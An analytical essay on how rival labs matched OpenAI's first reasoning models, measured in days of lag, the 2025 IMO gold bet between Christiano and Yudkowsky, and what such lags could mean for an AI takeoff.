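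Moonshot began by choosing questions whose answers were hard to guess. If a model can guess an answer, a verifiable reward will sometimes reinforce bad reasoning. *Kimi k1.5技术报告中文版* (2025), a Chinese translation of the Kimi k1.5 report, describes how the team removed multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions. For other general questions, the team asked the model to answer without reasoning and discarded those it got right within eight tries. A question whose answer can be guessed half the time has a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving this filter, compared with 92 per cent for one that can be guessed one time in a hundred.

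Next, the team fine-tuned the model on a small set of long chains of thought that they had produced by careful prompting and checked for correctness. The chains included planning, evaluating steps, reconsidering them and exploring alternatives. Gandhi and colleagues later found that a base model needs similar habits before RL works well. R1 also had this kind of warm-up, unlike R1-Zero.

For the RL itself, Moonshot used a variant of an algorithm called online mirror descent. In its textbook form, each round starts from the current model $\pi_i$ and looks for a new model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

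$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}[\,r(q,y)\,]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_i).$$

Here $r(q,y)$ is the reward, as before, KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the current ones, and $\tau$ sets the penalty for moving. The best possible new model is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid q)\ \propto\ \pi_i(y\mid q)\,e^{r(q,y)/\tau}.$$

If $\tau=1$ and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e\approx 2.7$. A model that starts by answering 10 per cent of questions correctly would reach 23 per cent after one round, 45 after two and 69 after three. Real training only approximates this. Like DeepSeek's GRPO, Moonshot's version compares each answer with others to the same question.

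Moonshot let the model use up to 128,000 tokens, about twice R1-Zero's final limit. Very long answers slow down training because the rest of the system has to wait for them, so Moonshot stopped these answers partway, saved them and continued them in a later round. It also moved from easier questions to harder ones and trained the model more on those it often got wrong.

Long answers are expensive for users too, so Moonshot added a reward for brevity. Among several answers to one question, with lengths from $\ell_{\min}$ to $\ell_{\max}$, an answer of length $\ell$ gets

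$$\lambda=0.5-\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}.$$

A correct answer receives $\lambda$ points for its length, from 0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer can lose points for being long but gains none for being short. According to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, a second round of RL that encouraged brevity shortened answers by about 20 per cent on the AIME and 10 per cent on the MATH problems. A version of the model trained to give short answers solved 60.8 per cent of the AIME problems, more than o1-preview did.

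Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek used tree search, a network to predict rewards or a judge of individual reasoning steps. Pandaily's *Follow-Up On OpenAI, China's o1-Class Reasoning Models Are Being Introduced* (2025) presents these omissions as a possible weakness, since neither company had "successfully incorporated" the more complex techniques. So even in January 2025, it was not obvious to observers that the simpler recipe was better.

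Two teams succeeded with different algorithms, which suggests that neither algorithm was the crucial ingredient. But the teams were not fully independent, since they had read the same research and seen the same announcement from OpenAI. Both presented early reasoning models in November 2024; Moonshot's was a mathematics model called k0-math.

### One follower, several lags

A lag compares the dates on which two companies reached the same level. If $t_{\text{lead}}(s)$ is when the leader first had a public model scoring at least $s$, and $t_{\text{follow}}(s)$ is the same date for the follower, then the lag at that level is

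$$L(s)=t_{\text{follow}}(s)-t_{\text{lead}}(s).$$

The result can vary greatly with $s$, even for the same two companies. The table shows several versions for the first reasoning models, using ECI scores and Epoch AI's listed release dates.

| Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's conclusive internal results, October or November 2023 | DeepSeek releases R1 | about 14 or 15 months |
| OpenAI releases o1-preview | DeepSeek releases R1, the first rival model to score higher | 130 days |
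| OpenAI first matches R1's eventual score, with the full o1 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 34 days |
| OpenAI releases the full o1 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first rival model to score higher | 104 days |
| OpenAI releases the full o1 | Alibaba releases Qwen3-235B Thinking, the first Chinese model to score higher | 220 days |
| OpenAI releases the full o1 | DeepSeek releases V3.2-Exp, its first model to score higher | 286 days |

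DeepSeek was therefore 34, 130 or 286 days behind OpenAI, depending on the level used to measure the lag. R1 was much better than o1-preview, but OpenAI had already replaced that model, and DeepSeek needed another eight months to pass the replacement.

The measured lag also depends slightly on which release dates are used. Epoch AI dates the full o1 to 17 December, when developers gained access, although ChatGPT subscribers had it on 5 December. It dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March in one data set and 25 March in another. Depending on the dates chosen, the gap between the two models is 98 to 116 days.

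Uncertainty in the scores matters more. The 90 per cent ranges for o1-preview (132.2 to 139.3) and R1 (137.3 to 140.8) overlap, so R1 may not have been ahead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.9 points below the full o1, well within the margin of error, so Anthropic may have matched o1 after 69 days, five weeks before Google passed it.

The same problem affects o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model. xAI's Grok 4, released 84 days after o3, scored 0.15 points lower, which is effectively a tie. The first rival model to score clearly higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released 216 days after o3 and 333 days after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024.

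Two indexes can give the same lag for opposite reasons. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also puts R1's lag at 130 days, using an index from the company Artificial Analysis. It compares each open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, with the first proprietary model that scored at least as well. R1's lag is counted from the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, so at least one of them matched or beat R1 on this index. On the ECI, R1 beat both.

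Counting from 2023 has a different weakness, because it compares a private result with a public release. A consistent comparison would end when DeepSeek first had equally convincing internal results, but nobody outside the company knows when that was. OpenAI's prototype was also probably much weaker than R1. The figure of 14 or 15 months is still useful because it includes OpenAI's private head start, which the public lag leaves out.

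### Why richer companies were not first

DeepSeek was ahead of Google at some stages of catching up with OpenAI, but not all. It was earlier than Google with a preview and with a model that clearly beat o1-preview. But Google released a reasoning model a month before R1, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first rival model to pass the full o1. People asked at the time why a Chinese company had caught up before Anthropic and Google, which had far more money and computing power, but for Google the question is partly mistaken.

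Google may also have had less reason to hurry. In February 2025, its conventional Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135.80 on the ECI, against 135.77 for o1-preview. Its conventional models had caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model on general ability, though not on the hardest mathematics. Whether this affected Google's decisions is conjecture.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports in a footnote a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and calls the claim plausible. If this is true, Anthropic spent only a small part of its 165-day lag working out the method. The other five months would have gone into scaling it up, testing, and building a product. Anthropic did choose to build a single model with optional extended thinking, which was more ambitious than a separate reasoning model. But no public record shows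 how the company divided its time.

Outsiders suggested two other explanations soon after DeepSeek's preview. Anthropic and Google might have been working through safety concerns, or Anthropic might already have had an internal reasoning model and been using its outputs to improve the public Claude. Both are possible, but neither is publicly documented.

There is better evidence that priorities mattered. A large budget does little for a method until the company decides to spend it on that method. The competing laboratory in Noam Brown's story changed its research agenda only after seeing o1, and DeepSeek's early plans pointed towards search and models that judge each reasoning step.

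Computing power does not explain the order of the releases. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used $3.5\times10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 3, almost ninety times its estimate for R1, yet Grok 3 came out four weeks later. The size of the pretraining run may even have delayed xAI, which had to finish it before releasing the model.

The readiness of base models probably mattered too. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, on 26 December 2024, 25 days before R1, so it could not have released R1 in October, however well it understood o1. The R1-Zero run was short, so DeepSeek probably spent some of the 130 days waiting for a strong enough base model.

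Meta is the clearest case of a rich company falling behind. Its Llama 4 models of April 2025 scored 133.0 and 130.5, below o1-preview, although Meta had reportedly formed special teams to study R1 (The Decoder, *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models*). Epoch AI lists no other Meta model until Muse Spark a year later, when DeepSeek's recipe had been public for 443 days. The method can hardly have been secret or unaffordable for Meta, so the delay must have come largely from inside the company. During this period Meta reportedly considered abandoning its largest Llama 4 model, and it hired heavily for a new AI group, which fits a company rebuilding its whole programme.

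### How the method reached other companies

*Keeping up with the GPTs* lists several ways knowledge leaves a leading laboratory. Researchers gossip and change employers, and competitors reconstruct methods from public information. The essay also describes a "four-minute mile" effect, in which a company that sees a rival succeed puts more people and computing power into the same problem. The name refers to the running record that several athletes broke once one had shown it was possible.

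OpenAI's launch post was enough to produce that effect, even though it left out the recipe. Similarly, in biology, a partial description was enough for a small academic team to come close to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but not to match it. DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 in late 2020 and described its design only in outline. Epoch AI notes that the team published its rival, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months, on the same day that DeepMind published the details. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a measure of accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90.

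Researchers moved between the leading companies, as Brown's former colleague did, but there is no public evidence that any of them took o1's recipe to another laboratory. If Anthropic needed only two weeks, as has been hinted, it may have had inside knowledge, or its researchers may have already built most of the parts.

Distillation was a quicker way to get some of the results. By the end of 2024, some researchers were openly querying o1 through its API and fine-tuning models on the long solutions it returned. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to distil it into smaller models, a tiny fraction of what R1's base model had trained on. The essay's guess is that distillation can save several times as much computing power as it uses, but probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. A company still has to build its own RL system to surpass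 the model it copies.

The most likely explanation for the timing is that o1 changed the seven companies' priorities and their earlier work determined how quickly they could respond. If their schedules had been unrelated, their releases would probably have been spread over more than five and a half months. Either o1 prompted them to act, or improving base models had made the method work for all of them at about the same time. DeepSeek and Moonshot had early versions ready within ten weeks, which would have been hard without earlier work on RL.

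After January 2025, competitors could work from two reports and examine R1 itself instead of guessing. Mistral, for example, trained Magistral with a modified version of GRPO. The later releases in the timeline are therefore weaker evidence about how long OpenAI could have kept its lead if nobody had published.

### Whether four months was typical

DeepSeek caught up with o1-preview unusually quickly for a Chinese company. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the best US ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, which is close to that minimum. If the first reasoning models had depended on an insight that only OpenAI could find, OpenAI's lead should have been longer than usual.

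Open-weight models show a similar pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures how long open models took to match a series of scores first reached by closed ones. The gap was smallest around the release of R1, at about 4.3 months, and has grown since. By spring 2026, it was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. According to the analysis, companies hosting open models sometimes run them badly, which would make the private gap look too large. The analysis also dates each gap to when an open model closes it, so the low point around R1 comes largely from the releases in question.

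Epoch AI's own estimates are shorter. It put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and at four months, or 8 points on the ECI, in May 2026. At the average pace since o1, gaining 8 points would take more than four months, so either the leading companies must have been improving quickly in early 2026 or the open models were uneven.

The measured lag for a single model can change by half a year depending on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it was about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public. On the ECI, the first model to reach V4 Pro's score was GPT-5, more than eight months earlier, which supports the longer estimate.

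In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 upset the usual view that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3's ECI score of 157.3 put it 133 days behind GPT-5.4 Pro, almost exactly as far as R1 was behind o1-preview.

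K3 was much further behind at hacking. In tests by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint team from the British and US governments' AI institutes, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. On 41 tasks based on flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. A model that is four months behind overall can be much further behind in a field where its developer has less data or has put in less effort.

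In the latest figures, from December 2026, Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Meta's Llama 3.1, a conventional model released two months before o1-preview, was 71 days behind. On this measure, R1's lag of 130 days is unremarkable, and open-weight models were closer to the frontier both shortly before reasoning models appeared and two years after they appeared.

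These figures measure the overall gap between companies, which is not quite the same as the time one method takes to spread. Nearly every leading developer now trains reasoning models, yet the gaps remain. *Keeping up with the GPTs* attributes them mainly to computing power, noting that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. So a rival can know everything important about a method and still have models that are months behind in capability.

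## A recorded bet: gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

In 2021 and 2022, before reasoning models existed, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects fairly smooth progress, gave it 8 per cent. Yudkowsky, who expects sharper jumps, gave it at least 16 per cent. Reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold in July 2025. Because both men made their forecasts beforehand, they could not fit them to the result, which is an advantage over most arguments about o1. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two, but it is better evidence that AI was improving quickly than that it improves in jumps.

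### The forecasts and the reasons for them

The IMO is a contest for secondary-school students. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. They write full proofs, and graders score each one out of seven. About 8 per cent of contestants win gold, according to Marcus in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* Winning gold usually requires solving five problems, though sometimes four are enough.

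In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a disagreement that events would soon settle. Yudkowsky had named several things that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling in a four-year span before AI changes everything, but those could take decades to test. The best candidate they found was automated theorem proving.

Yudkowsky suspected that theorem proving needed one enabling idea, not just more money, much as AlphaGo had combined neural networks with tree search. He said somebody might already have published the key trick in a paper he hadn't read. He would not have been surprised by striking results in 2023 and an IMO gold in 2024.

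Christiano initially put the chance of an AI winning gold at about 1 per cent in 2024 and less than 4 per cent by the end of 2025. He expected progress, because theorem proving had received little investment and probably had easy improvements left, but not enough for gold. He then looked through ten years of IMO problems. Four years looked out of reach for a very good theorem prover, four looked tough but possible, and in two he could imagine it winning gold. He raised his estimate for gold to 8 per cent and kept 4 per cent for an AI solving the hardest problem.

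Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would reach gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. They staked credibility rather than money. Christiano would not count a silver or bronze for either side, since he thought those much more likely. Yudkowsky had put the chance of gold at "at least 16%" without much study, and Christiano later treated this as exactly 16%.

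### Silver with formal proofs, then gold in ordinary language

AI nearly reached gold in 2024 with a method quite different from o1's. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, that together solved four of that year's six problems. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It combined a language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning algorithm that mastered Go and chess, and it learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. This was close to the AlphaGo-like idea Yudkowsky had described. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, which are about counting and arranging things.

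A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both used models that read the official questions and wrote proofs in ordinary language. The table compares the three attempts.

| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | Experimental reasoning model |
| Form of the questions | Experts translated them into formal language | Official text | Official text |
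| Time | Up to three days for a problem | 4.5 hours a session | 4.5 hours a session |
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Gold threshold | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Graders | Two mathematicians, both former gold medallists | IMO coordinators | Three former IMO medallists |

OpenAI's and Google's 2025 models both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, while Google waited for the organisers' permission and announced its own on 21 July. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) notes that the IMO confirmed the proofs but did not examine the system that produced them.

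Christiano had set out his conditions in advance in a comment on the play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. A system could write many candidate proofs and choose one, but a company could not make many separate attempts and report only the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. As far as outsiders can tell, both results meet these conditions.

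The mathematician Terence Tao warned that small changes of format, such as letting a team work in parallel and submit only its best answer, can turn a student who might miss bronze into a reliable gold medallist (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2025, *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*). His warning is a good reason not to equate the models with human gold medallists, but it matters less for the bet, because Christiano had allowed systems to select among their own proofs.

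His separate forecast about the hardest problem was correct. His rule normally selected problem six, but selected problem three if six was algebra and three was combinatorics, as in 2024. AlphaProof failed problem three that year, though it solved problem six, which only five human contestants did. In 2025 the rule selected problem six, which was combinatorics, and both models failed it.

### What OpenAI said was new

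Earlier reasoning models learned mostly from answers that a rule could check. An IMO answer is a proof that can run to several pages and take experts hours to grade. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, wrote that progress on such proofs required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards (announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*).

In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei and his colleagues Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown named three ingredients: better reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, letting the model think for hours instead of minutes, and running more computation in parallel with several agents. They did not explain how the training scored a proof, the detail a competitor would most want to know. The team chose not to use Lean because it wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics.

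After a great deal of computation on problem six, the model reported that it had no answer. Earlier reasoning models tended to produce a convincing but wrong solution, and Wei considered the change an early sign that the research was working.

The project developed much as o1 had, on a smaller scale. Wei had an idea that many colleagues doubted, and the evidence for it gradually improved. The ideas began to come together about six months before the interview, and the core team of three spent the last two months preparing for the contest. About two months before the contest, a colleague told Brown that he would take two-to-one odds against gold, which means he put the chance below a third. But the three relied on OpenAI's existing models, training systems and computing power, so the result took far more than the work of three people.

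Google's method had some of the same features. Luong and Lockhart describe a model that explores several solutions in parallel and was trained with new reinforcement learning techniques on data with more proofs and multi-step reasoning. Google also gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general hints about IMO problems. Brown said Google's approach differed somewhat from OpenAI's. So few details are public that nobody outside the companies can tell whether they found the same idea.

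### The size of the update

Bayes' rule turns the two forecasts into an update. Let $Y$ be the hypothesis that Yudkowsky's model of AI progress is the better one, and $C$ the hypothesis that Christiano's is. Then

$$\frac{P(Y\mid\text{gold})}{P(C\mid\text{gold})}=\frac{P(Y)}{P(C)}\times\frac{0.16}{0.08}.$$

Someone who began with even odds should now favour Yudkowsky's model by two to one, or about 67 per cent. Someone who began at 25 per cent should move to 40. Had no AI reached gold, the odds would have been multiplied by 0.84/0.92, which would have moved even odds only to 48 per cent. A gold was much stronger evidence than its absence would have been, because both men thought a gold unlikely.

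The answer depends heavily on which forecasts go into the calculation:

| Forecasts compared | Factor in Yudkowsky's favour | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's final 8% | 2 | 67% |
| Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's earlier 4% | 4 | 80% |
| Yudkowsky's 16% and an invented gradualist's 40% | 0.4 | 29% |

Christiano raised his estimate from 4 to 8 per cent within a week after looking at old problems, without any news about AI, so even the factor of two is unreliable. One reader of his post objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be far too large an update when neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark about doubling to a footnote.

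The last row of the table shows a deeper problem with the bet, which is that expecting smooth progress does not require a low forecast. Yudkowsky's forecast was higher, but someone who expected smooth and very fast progress could have said 40 per cent and done better than he did. The bet cannot separate the two forecasters' views on whether progress comes in jumps from their other views, including their guesses about how hard olympiad problems are for machines.

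Christiano nevertheless said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a very fast one, from 30 to perhaps 50 per cent. He would take it as evidence that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the slow growth of machine-learning systems does. Combined with his 8 per cent forecast for a gold, those figures imply that he gave it a 13 per cent chance if a hard takeoff was coming and 6 per cent if not. He also expected a gold to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent.

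### Fast progress or a jump

Christiano had also noted that the bet was a limited test of his view, because there was hardly any trend in theorem proving to extrapolate and few people had been working on it. His argument for continuous progress applies to crowded fields with heavy investment, where many competitors take the available small steps. Mathematics had become such a field for AI companies by 2025, but neither forecaster could have assumed that in 2021.

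Other forecasts suggest that much of the surprise came before o1. Mowshowitz quotes median predictions for the year of the first AI gold. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Forecasters had shortened their estimate by 17 years before reasoning models won gold one year earlier than the last median. Wei had also been too pessimistic, predicting in 2021 that models would score 30 per cent on the MATH problems by July 2025. Such errors continued after the gold. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast for the whole year, about the length of software tasks AI could do, looked clearly too conservative by early March.

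But the prediction market on the bet fell from 69 per cent after the silver in 2024 to 45 per cent a few days before the 2025 contest. Many traders evidently doubted that the existing methods would be enough, and Brown said the result surprised many researchers inside OpenAI too.

The difficulty of the problems makes the gold look less like a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems the models solved were rated from 5 to 25, while the sixth was rated 50, which Chen calls brutal. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. A normal year has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. A model that solved only the easy and medium ones would get 28 points, one short of the 2024 gold threshold.

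Models had also been approaching this level for months. No model did well at first on the March 2025 US olympiad, but by May Google's Deep Think had solved one of its problems, rated 30. Epoch AI thinks the IMO result mainly showed better reliability, since the models had one submission per problem and made no logical errors in five proofs. Better reliability is still a substantial advance where no rule can check the answer. But the result fits rapid improvement that crossed a threshold in a favourable year at least as well as it fits a sudden new ability.

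*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* treats the gold as the continuation of a trend. It starts from the length of task OpenAI's o3 could do, about 20 minutes, allows nine months of further progress inside the company, and assumes that this length doubles every three months. That gives 160 minutes, well above the 90 that contestants have per problem. A doubling time of four months would give 95 minutes, and METR's long-run figure of 196 days only about 53. A reader objected that calling something predictable afterwards is different from predicting it, and the estimate's sensitivity to the doubling time supports that objection.

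Christiano had expected any early gold to come from a conventional theorem prover in a year with a low threshold, and he thought language models very unlikely to solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. He was wrong about the route, since language models reached gold by writing ordinary proofs, though they still failed the hard combinatorics problem. According to Epoch AI, the company Harmonic solved the same five problems in 2025 with a model that writes formal proofs, so an AI might still have reached gold at about the same time if reasoning models had never appeared.

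OpenAI and Google announced their results two days apart, but this is only weak evidence that they were equally advanced. The IMO takes place once a year, so a company that reached gold-medal level in January and one that reached it in July would both have shown it in July. The timing suggests only that neither was more than about a year ahead. Google's near miss in 2024 does not narrow that range much, because it came from a different kind of system. But Google had also tried a natural-language system on the 2024 problems and called the results promising, so it was working on the approach that succeeded in 2025 before OpenAI released o1.

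Before the contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, so he had already accepted most of the surprise when the companies announced their golds. A reader commented under his 2022 post that the market later resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, with Christiano's confirmation. Yudkowsky had written on the market's page that he expected the two of them to work out how the debate had settled, and hoped they would write it up. They do not seem to have published a joint account.

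## What a lag of months would mean during takeoff

Rivals matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. This is fairly good evidence that several companies would enter takeoff close together, but much weaker evidence that they would stay close. Staying close depends on three assumptions that could fail: that research continues at its usual speed, that rivals learn what the leader has achieved, and that future advances will be no harder to copy than this one.

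### From quick copying to a shared takeoff

The case for a shared takeoff starts from Hanson's claim that one team can overtake everyone else only if progress is unusually lumpy. Reasoning training was worth about a year of ordinary progress, making it one of the larger advances of recent years, yet seven other companies had reasoning models within 165 days. If rivals can copy even an advance of that size so quickly, a company would need a series of exclusive discoveries to get far ahead.

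In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, the AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland wrote that he expected "proliferation by default". Many proposals for governing AI assume instead that only a few organisations will have enough computing power to develop the most advanced systems. The method behind R1 was little more than guessing and checking, and a version of R1 distilled into 7 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on several hard mathematics tests. If ordinary hardware can run such models, restricting chips will do less to contain them. Hoogland accepted that training still took industrial amounts of compute, but doubted that anyone could contain later models.

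Hoogland's argument is about how fast a given level of ability spreads, not how far ahead the leader is. Millions of people could be running last year's best model while one company has a far better one. Readers also pointed out that whoever has the most chips can run more copies of the same model and run each copy for longer on a problem. Cheap, widely available models might therefore help the owners of large data centres most.

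Another AI safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, used reasoning models as an example of smooth progress. In an online discussion after o1's release, he called them arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of the previous year and a half, but also "very continuous", noting that OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023. He still saw about a 10 per cent chance that a "big algorithmic breakthrough that occurs over the course of a month" would produce very powerful AI from a starting point well below that level. He gave roughly 40 per cent, with considerable uncertainty, to very powerful AI emerging after a new paradigm or algorithm "invented within a year" had sped up progress substantially, perhaps only briefly.

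OpenAI kept its method private for ten or eleven months after it had conclusive internal results. So when a shift "invented within a year" starts to matter, one company could still be the only one that has it. Even a forecaster who sees o1 as continuous with earlier progress can therefore put a substantial probability on a takeoff that begins with one developer ahead.

### What four months is worth

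The size of a lead depends on how much progress the leader makes during the lag. Let one unit be the progress that AI makes in a month at the usual pace. If the leader starts $G_0$ units ahead, and the leader and follower then do research at $s_L$ and $s_F$ times the usual speed, the gap after $t$ calendar months is

$$G(t)=G_0+(s_L-s_F)\,t.$$

R1 came out 130 days, or 4.3 months, after o1-preview. If the leader's research became ten times faster and the follower still reached every level 4.3 calendar months later, the gap would grow from 4.3 to 43 months of progress at the usual speed. That is slightly more than the 39 months between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

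The gap would not open at once. After one month it would be 13.3 months of ordinary progress, and it would reach 43 only when the follower got to the level at which the leader had sped up. If the follower then speeds up too, the gap stops growing. The result changes a great deal if the follower speeds up sooner, or by less:

| What the follower does | Gap in months of ordinary progress | Calendar lag |
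|---|---|---|
| Becomes ten times faster at the same time as the leader | 4.3 | 13 days |
| Becomes ten times faster one month later | 13.3 | 40 days |
| Becomes ten times faster 4.3 months later | 43 | 130 days |
| Becomes only five times faster, at the same time | 25.8 after 4.3 months, and growing | 78 days, and growing |

A follower's lag in months shrinks if it gets equally good AI researchers at the same time as the leader, which could happen if the leader sells access to the AI that does its research. A follower that has to build its own AI researchers first stays the same number of months behind but falls much further behind in capability.

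Progress might also keep accelerating. If the follower always trails by $L$ calendar months, the gap is the progress that the leader made during the last $L$ months:

$$G(t)=\int_{t-L}^{t}s_L(u)\,du.$$

Suppose the leader's speed doubles every two months and the lag $L$ is 4.3 months. Once the doubling has gone on for longer than the lag, the gap in months of ordinary progress is about 2.2 times the leader's current speed, measured as a multiple of today's speed. The gap is 22 months when the leader is moving at ten times today's speed, and more than 220 months at a hundred times.

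Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the main argument for expecting speeds like these. Once AI can do all of AI research, a company could run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. They would improve the software, giving the company better researchers on the same chips. Forethought estimates from past data that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, probably faster than the research effort behind it grows. If so, each round of improvement could more than make up for the next one being harder to find.

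This argument requires only ordinary software improvements that feed back into research, not a large insight. If it is right, Hanson's link between lumpiness and concentration no longer holds, because a company could pull away by reaching full automation a few months before the others. Hanson's general view suggests the reply that companies will automate research piece by piece with widely available tools, so none of them will get the whole speed-up first.

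The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. Forethought names two obstacles, a fixed supply of chips for experiments and training runs that take months, though it thinks researchers could plausibly work around both. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that if Anthropic replaced all its staff with AI, its research might go only twice as fast, or ten or twenty times as fast. If research went twice as fast, a fixed lag of 4.3 months would equal only 8.6 months of progress at the usual speed. One researcher told him that some tasks that took a year of a PhD a decade ago now take an afternoon, yet the field as a whole has advanced at a roughly constant rate.

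So far, there is little evidence of a lasting speed-up. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in three months. Wiblin reports that progress returned to its earlier rate over the next two months, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos heavily in their research. He thinks the jump probably came from training an unusually large model, but two data points are too few to confirm this. METR (2026) judged in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

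### A leader that keeps quiet

OpenAI helped its rivals by announcing o1 and selling access to it. A developer whose AI was speeding up its own research would have reasons to do neither.

The essayist Gwern argued in January 2025 that much of the value of a model like o1 lay in training its successor. When o1 finds a correct solution after many false starts, the company can cut out the dead ends and use the clean version as a training example. The next model then finds such solutions more directly and can solve harder problems, whose solutions become new examples. Chips that serve customers can't be used for this process, so Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, instead of using the chips to train o3. He suggested that outsiders might never see the intermediate models, just as Go players never saw AlphaZero a third of the way through its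 training, and that companies might sell only smaller models distilled from the best one.

For example, Gwern said that Anthropic had apparently kept a large Claude model private and distilled it into the update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that users nicknamed 3.6. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied rumours that a larger model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The training dates he gives fit the original version better than the update, so his denial may not cover Gwern's claim.

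Secrecy could lengthen a lag a lot. R1's lag was 14 or 15 months instead of four if counted from OpenAI's private prototype. If a company kept its breakthrough secret and held a one-year lead while its research ran at ten times the usual speed, it would be ahead by ten years of ordinary progress. Leaks might not help rivals much. News of Q* came out within weeks of OpenAI's breakthrough, but there is little sign that other companies changed their plans before they saw o1.

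However, a company that stops selling its best model gives up money that could buy chips. Wiblin says Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, and he thinks the company probably charges more than twice what it costs to answer a prompt. A rival that kept selling could use its profits to catch up. Gwern expected this constraint to weaken once research by very capable AI could pay for itself. In the same discussion, he wrote that the secrets behind o1 could not be kept, and that the harder part was having enough compute to use them.

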